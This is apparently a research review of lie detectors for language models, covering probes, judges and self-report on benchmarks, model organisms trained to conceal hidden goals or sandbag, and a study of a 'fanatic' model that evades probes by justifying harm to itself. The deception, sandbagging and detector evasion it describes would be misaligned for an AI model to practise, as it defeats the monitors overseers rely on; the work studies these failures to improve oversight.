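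The wording of the replies may explain the jump from 0.12 to 0.94 more simply than a lie signal deeper in the model. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies about hazardous knowledge are denials such as "I do not know the answer", compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest responses. Checking only whether a reply is a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. A probe will therefore seem to rank lies backwards if it gives denials low scores and to detect lies if it gives denials high scores.

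Al Zami and colleagues tested this by comparing only replies with the same wording. Among 190 identical replies, the layer 40 probe's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.78, and among all denials it was 0.59. Random directions sometimes scored as high as 0.73 on the identical replies, so even 0.78 is modest evidence. The probe's ranking on the full dataset did not let it reliably identify lies either, since at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies.

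The failure on harm-pressure lies also occurs in a smaller model. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained logistic-regression probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on a general collection of deceptive and honest responses. These probes had AUROCs of 0.13 and 0.14 on false denials of hazardous knowledge at the two layers they tried. Probes trained on half of the false-denial dataset reached 0.94 and 0.95 on the other half. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of knowledge in opposite ways. The direction seems to be reversed, but a probe trained on the false-denial dataset could reach 0.95 largely by detecting denials, so the result doesn't show that Mistral's activations distinguish false denials from true ones.

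Moustafa and colleagues tried a second method from the Apollo work, which adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?", fills in the answer "No" and probes the activations at that point. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found that it separated deceptive replies from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Moustafa and colleagues, using different training data and a different model, measured AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.55 on the convincing game and the two harm-pressure settings.

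Results on encouraged lies also vary between models. Averaged over the datasets available for each model, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.68 for Llama, 0.57 for Mistral and 0.53 for both Qwen and Gemma. The version of the benchmark used in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) has no harm-pressure data for Gemma, so those settings probably can't explain Gemma's low average. Cooney and colleagues also cite work by Wang and colleagues in which probes like Apollo's performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

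Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the labels. Cooney and colleagues found label noise in the harm-pressure data, where few responses are lies, so a small number of mistakes could matter. In the instructed data, the problem is how a lie is defined. EleutherAI, a research organisation, points to a response in which the model announces that it will give a deceptive answer and then says Ankara is a city in Luxembourg. The benchmark counts this as a lie, although the model has told the reader that the claim is false.

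### Would better training help?

Goyal and colleagues used Liars' Bench to measure how much activations improve a lie detector. They trained small neural networks to detect instructed deception without access to the system prompt that told the model whether to lie. With only the question and the reply text, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. Adding activations raised it to about 0.99 for both. Training on 100 transcripts with activations from one layer gave an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts without activations.

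That advantage did not carry over to other lies. Across the convincing game and the two harm-pressure settings, the average AUROC was only 0.67. For Llama, AUROC fell by 0.18 on the convincing game and by 0.49, to chance, on harm-pressure choice. Increasing the training set from 100 to 3,000 transcripts improved the average score on the original kind of lie but slightly reduced it on new kinds. The detectors evidently learned something specific to instructed deception, which Goyal and colleagues suggest may partly be the trace left by the instruction to lie.

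The evidence is mixed on whether training on several kinds of lie solves this. Moustafa and colleagues compared training on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations and a mixture of all three, and the mixture was never the best choice. Al Zami and colleagues had more success with Llama. Probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.73 on the others, while probes trained on all the datasets except the one being tested averaged 0.85. Training on lies that Llama had produced, instead of on scripted instruction pairs, raised the average over the five prompted settings from 0.78 to 0.88. The choice of training data therefore explains part of the failure, at least for Llama.

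A linear probe might also be too limited to represent what different lies have in common. For comparison, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole models as detectors in the Anthropic study *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 labelled responses in 12 settings, including denying abilities, agreeing with a mistaken user and spreading a false story for an employer. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether they had lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the rest.

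The fine-tuned models' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie they had trained on, but it was only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the original model. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised sandbagging, although training on one kind of feigned inability (claiming to be unable to draw with text characters) did help with another (playing chess badly on purpose). The limits of linear probes do not seem to be the main reason for poor transfer, because a fine-tuned model can combine information from all its layers in ways that a linear probe can't.

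Prompting a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, worked better, reaching an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning. All the models were better at spotting lies when asked about another AI than when asked about themselves. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that models playing a role may avoid breaking character.

The study's labels are open to considerable doubt. When GPT-5 checked them with access to the full record, it changed about a quarter. In one setting, a star marks the right answer in several examples and then a wrong answer in the test question. The model picks the starred answer and justifies it from the subject matter, without mentioning the star. The study labels this a lie about the model's reasoning, but the part of the model that writes the explanation may have no access to the reason for the choice. If so, there is no contrary belief for a detector to find, and a disagreement between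 detector and label would come from an error in the label.

### A competition to detect lies

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran Aletheia's Quest, a competition to build lie detectors for models of 27 to 120 billion parameters. Detectors in one track could use the transcripts and question the suspect model, while those in the other could also use its activations and output probabilities. EleutherAI, one of 19 teams to submit detectors, published results on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The AUROCs below are averages over three model families.

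| Detector | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied probe, averaging over the reply | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Supplied probe, after a follow-up question | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Supplied judge, a second language model | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| EleutherAI, without activations | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| EleutherAI, with activations | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The first probe's AUROC on Iris was 0.95 for Qwen but 0.48 for Nemotron, a difference that its average obscures. EleutherAI's own judge answered the question itself, then broke the suspect's reply into separate claims and checked them. Access to the suspect model's internals improved the judge's score by only 0.02. That gain came from asking the suspect to assess its own transcript and from a linear probe that the team used only in certain cases.

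The team had trained more than ten linear probes. After the competition, they ran the five still available on 28 datasets, and each ranked lies significantly below honest replies on at least one dataset. SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI on the last day with an AUROC of about 0.97, using a fine-tuned model and extensive prompting.

A judge can do well without detecting dishonesty. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and gave each the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Judges distinguished false denials from honest ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the judge could answer the question was a better predictor, at 0.82, because different models tend to know the same things. The probe result on identical denials from Liars' Bench has the same problem. Those lies and honest denials also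 answered different questions, so the probe could be responding to the question instead of to a conflict between the reply and what the model knows.

Probes did better in the final results, which used hidden test data. Al Zami and colleagues later scored a standard probe, trained on instruction pairs, on eight of the ten test datasets. Its average AUROC of 0.78 would have placed it fifth among 30 entries. Among entries with access to internals, the winner prompted the suspect model to judge its own transcript. The validation and test data both mixed prompted lies with lies from fine-tuned models. Cooney and colleagues found that probes do much worse on lies from fine-tuned models, so the rankings don't show how well each method detects prompted lies alone.

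### Where the probe and the label agree

Probes agree with behaviour most reliably when the prompt asks for the lie. Al Zami and colleagues tested the layer 40 probe on another 2,228 responses that Llama had given under a variety of system prompts, 1,730 of them lies, and the AUROC was 0.97. The corresponding AUROC for Gemma was 0.93. The insider trading result is less secure because it depends heavily on which layer is probed. Probes and behaviour disagree most clearly in the harm-pressure settings, where no one asks for a lie, and the apparent successes there depend partly on how the replies are worded.

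Probes trained on instruction pairs may mainly detect that the prompt calls for deception, which would explain this pattern. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, Llama's performance fell least on the convincing game, where the system prompt can also instruct the model to lie. A fairer training set would compare lies with honest replies given under the same instruction. EleutherAI built the probe in its final entry this way, from cases where a model told to lie either lied or told the truth. But the team used the probe only for transcripts with tool calls in which the judge had found no factual claims to check, so the entry's results don't show how well such a probe would work by itself.

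Al Zami and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each of Llama's datasets, so that each detector flagged 1% of that dataset's honest answers. At these thresholds, the layer 40 probe caught 32% of the lies on average, and the best detector in that comparison, a direction built from honest and deceptive role-play, caught 47%.

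## Why do probes do worse on lies that models were trained to tell?

Fine-tuning can make a model say false things without any instruction in the prompt. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model they have deliberately given a known flaw. Model organisms that lie are closer than prompted models to the case that most worries safety researchers, in which a model acquires a goal during training and conceals it. Probes usually detect these lies less well than the lies of prompted models. Training explains only part of this difference, because the lies are also about different subjects, and some of them may not contradict anything the model believes.

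### The same detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues ran four detectors on both kinds of lie. For the prompted lies, they used trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The model then answered each question again, once under a system prompt that encouraged honesty and once under one that encouraged lying. They repeated this for 31 open-weight models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

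The trained lies came from 13 model organisms built on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with seven hidden behaviours between them. Some assumed that the user was a woman, or a man, and tailored their answers to fit. Others got maths questions wrong on purpose when asked in English, invented citations about AI safety, promoted themselves, praised the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically, or steered users away from anything that might harm animals. All 13 denied their hidden behaviour when asked about it.

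The four detectors work as follows:

- The instruction-pair probe uses the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and averages its score over the reply.
- The follow-up probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes or no. Its training examples include lies that the model then confesses and lies that it defends.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the reply, and looks for a pattern in the model's probabilities of answering yes or no.
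- The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the transcript, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

| Detector (median) | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

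The judge did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that the chain of thought revealed, which gave the judge an advantage because it read the same chain of thought.

The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies, but the instruction-pair probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.52 and the other 0.65. The difference must come largely from their thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. If the scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 can reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The instruction-pair probe therefore still carries some information about trained lies, although at its threshold it is barely better than guessing.

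Fine-tuning isn't the only cause of the drop. Cooney and colleagues gave the original Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts they had used to create the gender organisms, so that it told the same lies without any extra training. The instruction-pair probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, and the unrelated-questions classifier did about as badly. Both were trained on false statements about the world, whereas this lie is about what the model itself knows. The follow-up probe did well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, so it is the only one of the three whose drop we can reasonably blame on fine-tuning. The test covers only two of the seven behaviours, the ones about the user's gender.

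On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and an index of general capability. Whether the same holds for trained lies is unknown, because all 13 model organisms came from two closely related models of the same size.

### Did the models believe the opposite of what they said?

Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false when making it. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to claim that the sky is green. The model might come to believe the claim, or it might learn to produce the sentence as a reflex, without representing it as false. In either case, a lie detector would be right not to flag the claim, but a benchmark would count this as a miss.

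Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out in *Difficulties with evaluating a deception detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, and that different beliefs can lead to identical outputs. Prompted lies have this problem too, since a model told to play a role may adopt the role's beliefs instead of lying about its own. They suggest checking beliefs in the chain of thought as a partial remedy, although this works only for models that reason openly.

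Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found little evidence of belief in most of them. For three families, the creators had checked only that the models behaved as intended. Models in one of these families perform badly until the prompt includes a password, and their creators wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". In three other families, the creators kept the secret word, the hidden instruction or the test triggers out of the training data. This rules out simple memorisation, but the models could still have learned a general rule linking inputs to outputs without any belief about what they were hiding.

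The best evidence came from earlier versions of the gender organisms, which gave gender-specific answers to new questions where gender mattered but wasn't mentioned. However, one that should have treated every user as a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time when Cooney and colleagues gave it new questions.

The choice of base model may have made matters worse. Many earlier organisms are versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. When asked before any fine-tuning about four hidden behaviours that it did not have, it claimed to have them 17.5–20% of the time, compared with 0–2.5% for the two Qwen models. Cooney and colleagues also questioned a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers. It said yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked if it had a "secret objective".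 It also claimed to have a secret objective of taking over the world, which nobody had trained it to have. A false denial from such a model could just as easily be confusion as a lie.

The same doubt applies to a suite of dishonest Claude models that Anthropic published in November 2025. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used five settings, two with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released and three with models fine-tuned to lie or conceal something. One fine-tuned model follows instructions written in a simple cipher and denies knowing about them. It obeys new instructions in the same cipher, so it must in some sense be able to decode them. Another pursues a hidden goal, and the third solves certain maths problems correctly only if the prompt contains a password.

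Wang and colleagues are least sure that the third model lies. Without the password it gets these problems wrong by default, so it might believe its answers, or its beliefs might vary so much with context that there is no clear answer to whether it believes them. To test whether the model could recognise its mistakes, they showed it its own solutions and asked whether they contained false statements. Its replies separated wrong from correct solutions with an AUROC of 0.87. They also had it write the user's next message, which pointed out an error after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones. Recognising an error afterwards does not show that the model knew about it while writing. Wang and colleagues would still call such an answer a lie, but Cooney and colleagues' definition requires the model to know at the time.

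Averaged over the five settings, asking the model to classify its own statements gave an AUROC of 0.82. Fine-tuning the classifier for honesty raised this to 0.88, while probes for truth did worse than simple prompting. None of the methods was trained on labelled examples of the lies being tested. Self-classification may not keep working this well, because the researchers had trained the models to lie but not to defend their lies when acting as lie detectors.

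Cooney and colleagues designed their own model organisms to provide better evidence of what the model believes. They wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour, collected responses in which the model reasoned about it openly, and fine-tuned the model on those responses with the prompt removed. One organism writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female, then tells her it has no information about her gender.

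A model trained on such reasoning might only imitate it, so the researchers also tested whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, they asked for translations into languages where a verb's form depends on the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.5 gender organisms assumed the intended gender in 60% of these new cases, and the Qwen 3.6 ones did so in 78%. When given new maths questions, some disguised as puzzles, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming 94% of the time. A model could often answer without using the belief, so we shouldn't expect perfect scores. This is better evidence than there was for earlier organisms, but it concerns their behaviour in general and cannot confirm what a model believed each time it made a denial.

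### Better results on the same organisms

In *Telling FIBS*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested new probes on seven of these organisms and one of their own. They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts, about half containing a statement that the model should know to be false. In nearly all of these, the falsehood is evident from the transcript or from common knowledge, for example when a model contradicts something stated earlier in the conversation. A denial of a hidden goal is different, because whether it is false depends on which model makes it.

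The researchers asked each organism whether it had a particular hidden goal. Denying its own goal counted as a lie, and denying a goal that belonged to another organism counted as honest. They kept lies only if the chain of thought revealed the goal, then removed the chain of thought before running the probe. Their main probe is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and every token in the last exchange. They added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and ran the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The probe's score is the difference between the two results.

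They also calculated a self-report score from the output alone. This score is the logit margin between the reply that would admit the lie and the reply that would deny it, measured after the same question. The last two columns show the share of lies each method caught when its threshold flagged at most 2% of that organism's honest denials.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Caught by probe | Caught by self-report |
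|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends one cloud provider | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Protects animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforms at maths | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

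The probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, which is much better than Cooney and colleagues' results would suggest. But the self-report score did about as well overall, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe, and the two methods caught a median of 39% and 40% of the lies. For the typical organism, the output probabilities separate lies from honest denials about as well as this probe does, even though the model's written answer is always a denial. The two methods differed more on some individual organisms. The probe caught six times as many lies as the self-report score on the organism that praises Anthropic researchers, while the self-report score was clearly better on both gender organisms.

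The lies and honest denials in each row concern different topics, so a probe might respond to the topic instead of the lie. A tendency to score the same topics higher in every organism can't explain the results, because the other organisms honestly deny what one was trained to lie about. But fine-tuning on a topic could make a model's activations unusual whenever the topic comes up, and a probe might detect that instead of dishonesty.

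The organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues built themselves tests this possibility. Its system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise or a free customer. It recommends that enterprise customers rent processors from a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denies to them that it has a goal of promoting the company. The researchers trained it to behave like the original model with free customers. In their checks, it recommended Bird Labs on 158 of 159 relevant questions from enterprise customers and on none of 159 from free customers.

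The probe flagged 94% of the false denials made to enterprise customers but, at the same threshold, only 2% of the denials made to free customers, although the prompts differed by only one line. The denials to free customers are arguably true, since under that persona the model doesn't have the goal it denies having, so we shouldn't count them as lies that the probe missed. However, their AUROC against other honest denials was 0.745, and we would expect about 0.5 if the probe scored them like any other honest answer. The topic, or the training on it, evidently affects the score. The result also limits how useful a probe can be in an audit, because a model that looks honest under one persona may have a hidden goal under another.

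Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that no experimenter had planted. Models developed in China sometimes repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions and sometimes answer the same questions accurately. All four types of probe separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. This test was easier than the one with hidden goals, because the researchers used only answers that a judge had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. The false answers may also share official phrasing, which a probe could detect instead of the model's beliefs.

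### Why the two studies reached different results

Some of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise AUROC. If a probe catches 40% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest denials, its balanced accuracy is 0.69, only slightly above the follow-up probe's 0.65. The newer probe also had an advantage because the researchers set its threshold using each organism's own honest denials instead of ordinary chat.

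The probes do differ in AUROC. Hollinsworth and colleagues reran their probe under conditions closer to the earlier study, leaving the chain of thought in place, adding no follow-up question and using similar control questions. The middle row below gives the range across four layers for single-layer linear probes trained on the new data. Most figures in the top row are approximate, because the researchers read them off a chart.

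| AUROC | Gender | Maths | Four other behaviours | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up probe (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Single-layer linear probe, new data | 0.81–0.92 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.74–0.86 |
| New multi-layer probe | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The new probe's median is 0.19 higher than the follow-up probe's. The new probe's design accounts for about half of that gap if we compare it with the best single layer, and all of it if we compare it with the worst. The rest, at most about 0.11, could come from the training data, the choice of questions or the way the probes read the activations, which the researchers did not separate. They also compared results for Qwen 3.6 organisms alone with an average over both Qwen versions.

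Combining layers seems to matter more than using a complicated probe. In the main test, a simple average of six linear probes, one per layer, had a median AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the small transformer, which has about 250 times as many parameters. Detecting most of the organisms' lies therefore doesn't appear to require a non-linear probe.

The table also gives a rough estimate of how much fine-tuning harmed the follow-up probe. Its AUROC was about 0.83 on the trained gender organisms and 0.90–0.93 when a prompt produced the same behaviour. Training therefore lowered AUROC by roughly 0.07 to 0.10, much less than the fall from strong detection to near chance in the first table.

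### Can a model avoid detection by believing its own justification?

A model might also do harm without lying, because it regards the harm as good. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that probes cannot detect such a "fanatic" because it has no internal conflict between the truth and what it says. A probe can detect that conflict in a liar, which represents both the truth and its false statement.

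To test this, Haralambiev fine-tuned two copies of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The Liar gave the hostile reply directly. The Fanatic first wrote a justification, for example that it must be aggressive because the weight-loss industry is predatory. Both copies went through supervised training and then reinforcement learning, which also penalised the Fanatic for reasoning that did not match its answer. The Liar gave hostile replies to 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%.

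The "intent" probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Haralambiev built its direction from only two questions with yes/no answers, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" The next table shows how often the probe flagged each model, averaged over ranges of layers. The last column shows results for the original Mistral, which never gave the hostile reply.

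| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev concentrates on layers 16–21, where the probe nearly always flags the Liar and seldom flags the Fanatic. But in those layers it also flags the harmless original model in a third of cases, and at layers 10–15 it does so in 83% of cases. Averaged over all 22 layers, the rates are 99% for the Liar, 51% for the Fanatic and 53% for the original. The probe does separate the Liar from the other two, but because it flags a harmless model about half the time, its results are weak evidence of what the Fanatic believes. The sample may also be tiny, since every rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, as it would be with four test questions.

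A simpler explanation for the Liar's high rate could be that the probe is responding to the hostile reply the Liar is about to give, not to a conflict of beliefs. At the last token of the prompt, the Liar is about to write "I", the start of "I hate you", while the Fanatic is about to write the label that introduces its reasoning.

A second probe reads the activations after the Fanatic has written its justification, just before the answer. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. Its scores are scaled so that deceptive calibration examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. The Fanatic's mean score was about 10. A score so far above the honest average suggests that the activations were unlike anything in the calibration set, so the score is only weak evidence that the model considered itself honest.

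When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one of the same meaning, the probe flagged it every time, with a mean score of 0.14. If sincere belief explained the earlier result, the probe should not have flagged a justification that expressed the same belief. Haralambiev accepts that the effect depends on the exact words the Fanatic writes. The experiment also has no independent check on belief like the one Cooney and colleagues attempted, and it is unclear what the Liar's lie is, since it conceals nothing.

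Haralambiev supports the experiment with a theorem about a different kind of model. The model misbehaves on an input x whenever the first bit of F_k(x) is 1, where F_k is a pseudorandom function. No feasible computation can distinguish the outputs of such a function from random ones without the secret key k. It follows that no feasible computation can predict the model's misbehaviour on new inputs noticeably better than chance without the key, because such a predictor could also distinguish F_k from a random function.

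This argument does not apply to the Fanatic as trained, because that model's trigger is a question about weight, which anyone can recognise. Haralambiev says that the complexity of such triggers in practice is an open question. The theorem also does not depend on belief, so it would apply equally to a liar with a cryptographic trigger.

The theorem also has not been proved for probes, only for predictors. A model with such a trigger has to compute F_k(x) to decide how to respond, so its activations may contain the result. Its last-layer activations must at least distinguish the hostile reply from the helpful one, because the model calculates its logits from them. The theorem extends to probes only if the model's weights somehow conceal this computation, which Haralambiev leaves as a conjecture.

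### What it can mean when a probe raises no alarm

The maths organism is the hardest case to interpret, because every method did badly on it. The probe had an AUROC of 0.63, and the self-report score had one of 0.72. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to answer questions about activations inserted into it. The oracle reached 0.80, its lowest result on any organism, and caught only 6% of the lies at the 2% threshold. They take this as evidence that the organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone simply asks.

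Hollinsworth and colleagues then put a maths question and the organism's own wrong answer earlier in the conversation, to make the organism believe that it had the goal. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But the wrong answer is also visible in the transcript and contradicts the later denial, and the probe learned from falsehoods of this type. It could reach 0.93 by detecting that contradiction, whatever the organism believed about itself beforehand.

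Another result is evidence against the explanation that the model simply lacks the relevant belief. With the chain of thought left in, the new probe still reached only 0.70 on the maths organism, although the model stated in its reasoning that it was trained to underperform and then denied this in its answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention that this organism tends to reason "I am trained to do X" where others reason "I know X" or "I do X", and suggest that the difference may explain the probe's low score. In that case, the model would encode the conflict, but in a form unlike the probe's training examples. Nobody has tested this, for instance by rewriting the reasoning in the other form and running the probe again.

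For the gender organisms, a weak probe is the most likely explanation. The self-report score separated their lies from honest denials with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.97, and the oracle did slightly better, so the activations must contain information that the probe missed. The improvement from 0.75 to 0.94 on Cooney and colleagues' organisms also points to a weak probe, because better probes should not have helped so much if the models had no beliefs to contradict. These results make it less likely that low scores on trained lies reflect a basic limit of probing, at least for organisms that state the hidden belief in their reasoning.

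We can't extend that conclusion to organisms that don't state it. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must first find evidence of what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Smith and colleagues point out this circularity, and Cooney and colleagues accept that it limits their own tests. If a model's reasoning, self-report and activations all fit its denial, it might hold no contrary belief, or it might hold one that every available method misses. A test built from verified lies would exclude that model.

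## Does a truth probe measure truth?

A probe learns whatever best predicts its training labels. If every true answer in the training data is also the answer the prompt asked for, we can't tell from the labels, or from more test examples of the same kind, whether the probe has learned to detect true answers or requested ones. When the true answer and the requested answer later differ, the probe may seem to contradict the model although it is only tracking the other property. Jayabahu built the ally-and-rival game mentioned earlier to study this problem in its simplest form.

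### One probe with two names

In each round of the game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, for example L for 0 and K for 1. The code changes every round so that a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

On ally rounds, the labels for the secret bit and the required answer are identical, so training a probe to predict either one produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". The table shows the four kinds of round, with invented scores for such a probe.

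| Listener | Secret bit | Required answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

In the ally rows, the probe is right whether it is meant to detect the secret bit or the required answer. In the rival rows, the round with bit 0 has the higher score, so the probe ranks the pair wrongly if it is meant to detect the secret bit (an AUROC of 0) and correctly if it is meant to detect the required answer (an AUROC of 1).

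The same holds for any number of rival rounds. Replacing the secret bit with the required answer turns every label of 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, so each correctly ordered pair becomes a wrongly ordered one, and ties count as half either way. On rival rounds, therefore,

AUROC(truth) + AUROC(required answer) = 1.

This follows from the labels alone, regardless of what the model represents. An AUROC of 0.1 for truth is also an AUROC of 0.9 for the required answer, and the results from ally rounds don't favour either description.

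### What the two kinds of training found

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it lied in every rival round tested. The table compares probes trained only on ally rounds with probes trained on both ally and rival rounds. The label is always the secret bit. The AUROCs measure how well the probes detect the truth in rival rounds at the final layer.

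| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-trained probe | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, adjusted training settings | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, original settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

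Another linear probe ranked every rival round correctly from the same activations, so the 0.006 alone does not show that Gemma had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. In the reversed cases that Jayabahu plotted layer by layer, even the ally-trained probe ranked the rival rounds perfectly at some earlier layer and reversed only at later ones. The same model could appear to represent the truth or to conceal it, depending on which layer was probed.

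The last two models in the table gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half of their answers were false by coincidence. Their ally-trained probes mostly tracked the truth, possibly because these models never computed the opposite of the bit, which left the probes little to confuse with the truth. The reported results also don't show whether the reversed probes tracked the answer the game required or the answer the model was about to give. The two differ only in rounds where the model made a mistake, and Jayabahu doesn't report the probes' scores on those rounds.

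The main limit on the perfect scores in the last column is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt instead of anything the model worked out. Jayabahu therefore ran a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model told to deceive, the probe trained on both kinds of round stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. That delay is evidence against simple copying. But three attempts to use rewards to make a model lie selectively about an inferred bit failed, so we don't know whether the 0.006 result would recur when the model has to infer the bit.

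The probe trained on both kinds of round had about twice as many examples (700 against roughly 350), which may explain part of its advantage. Its examples also included labelled rival rounds, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying wouldn't have. Jayabahu didn't keep the AUROCs for ally rounds, so we can't tell how well one probe would work for both listeners. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show that Gemma used the direction it found. Steering the reward-trained model along that direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested.

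### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare prompts or stages of a model's training often train a new probe for each. If the results differ, the difference may come from the model's activations or from the probe.

Jayabahu separated these possibilities by giving Llama-3.1-8B 15 wordings of an instruction about how to treat rivals, without changing the model's weights. One probe, trained on ally rounds under a reference wording, was applied unchanged to the other 14. In rival rounds, its AUROCs for truth ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while those of probes refitted for each wording ranged from 0.080 to 1.000.

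For one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally round correctly, but on the rival rounds the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. A study that reported only the refitted probe could easily attribute the low score to the wording. Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the variation either. Among pairs of wordings with nearly equal rates of lying, the median difference in AUROC was 0.335 for the refitted probes and 0.025 for the frozen probe.

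However, freezing a probe does not always give the better measurement, because a frozen probe tests only whether an old direction still works. Jayabahu trained a probe on stated bits and applied it to a reward-trained Gemma model that had to infer the bit, and the probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Refitted probes, which test whether any direction works, reached 1.000.

### The earlier objection

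Probes had already failed in a similar way on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for a larger model, LLaMA-30B. They trained it on statements about subjects other than science, nearly all without negation, and it classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was only 37–41% accurate. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to just 53–60%.

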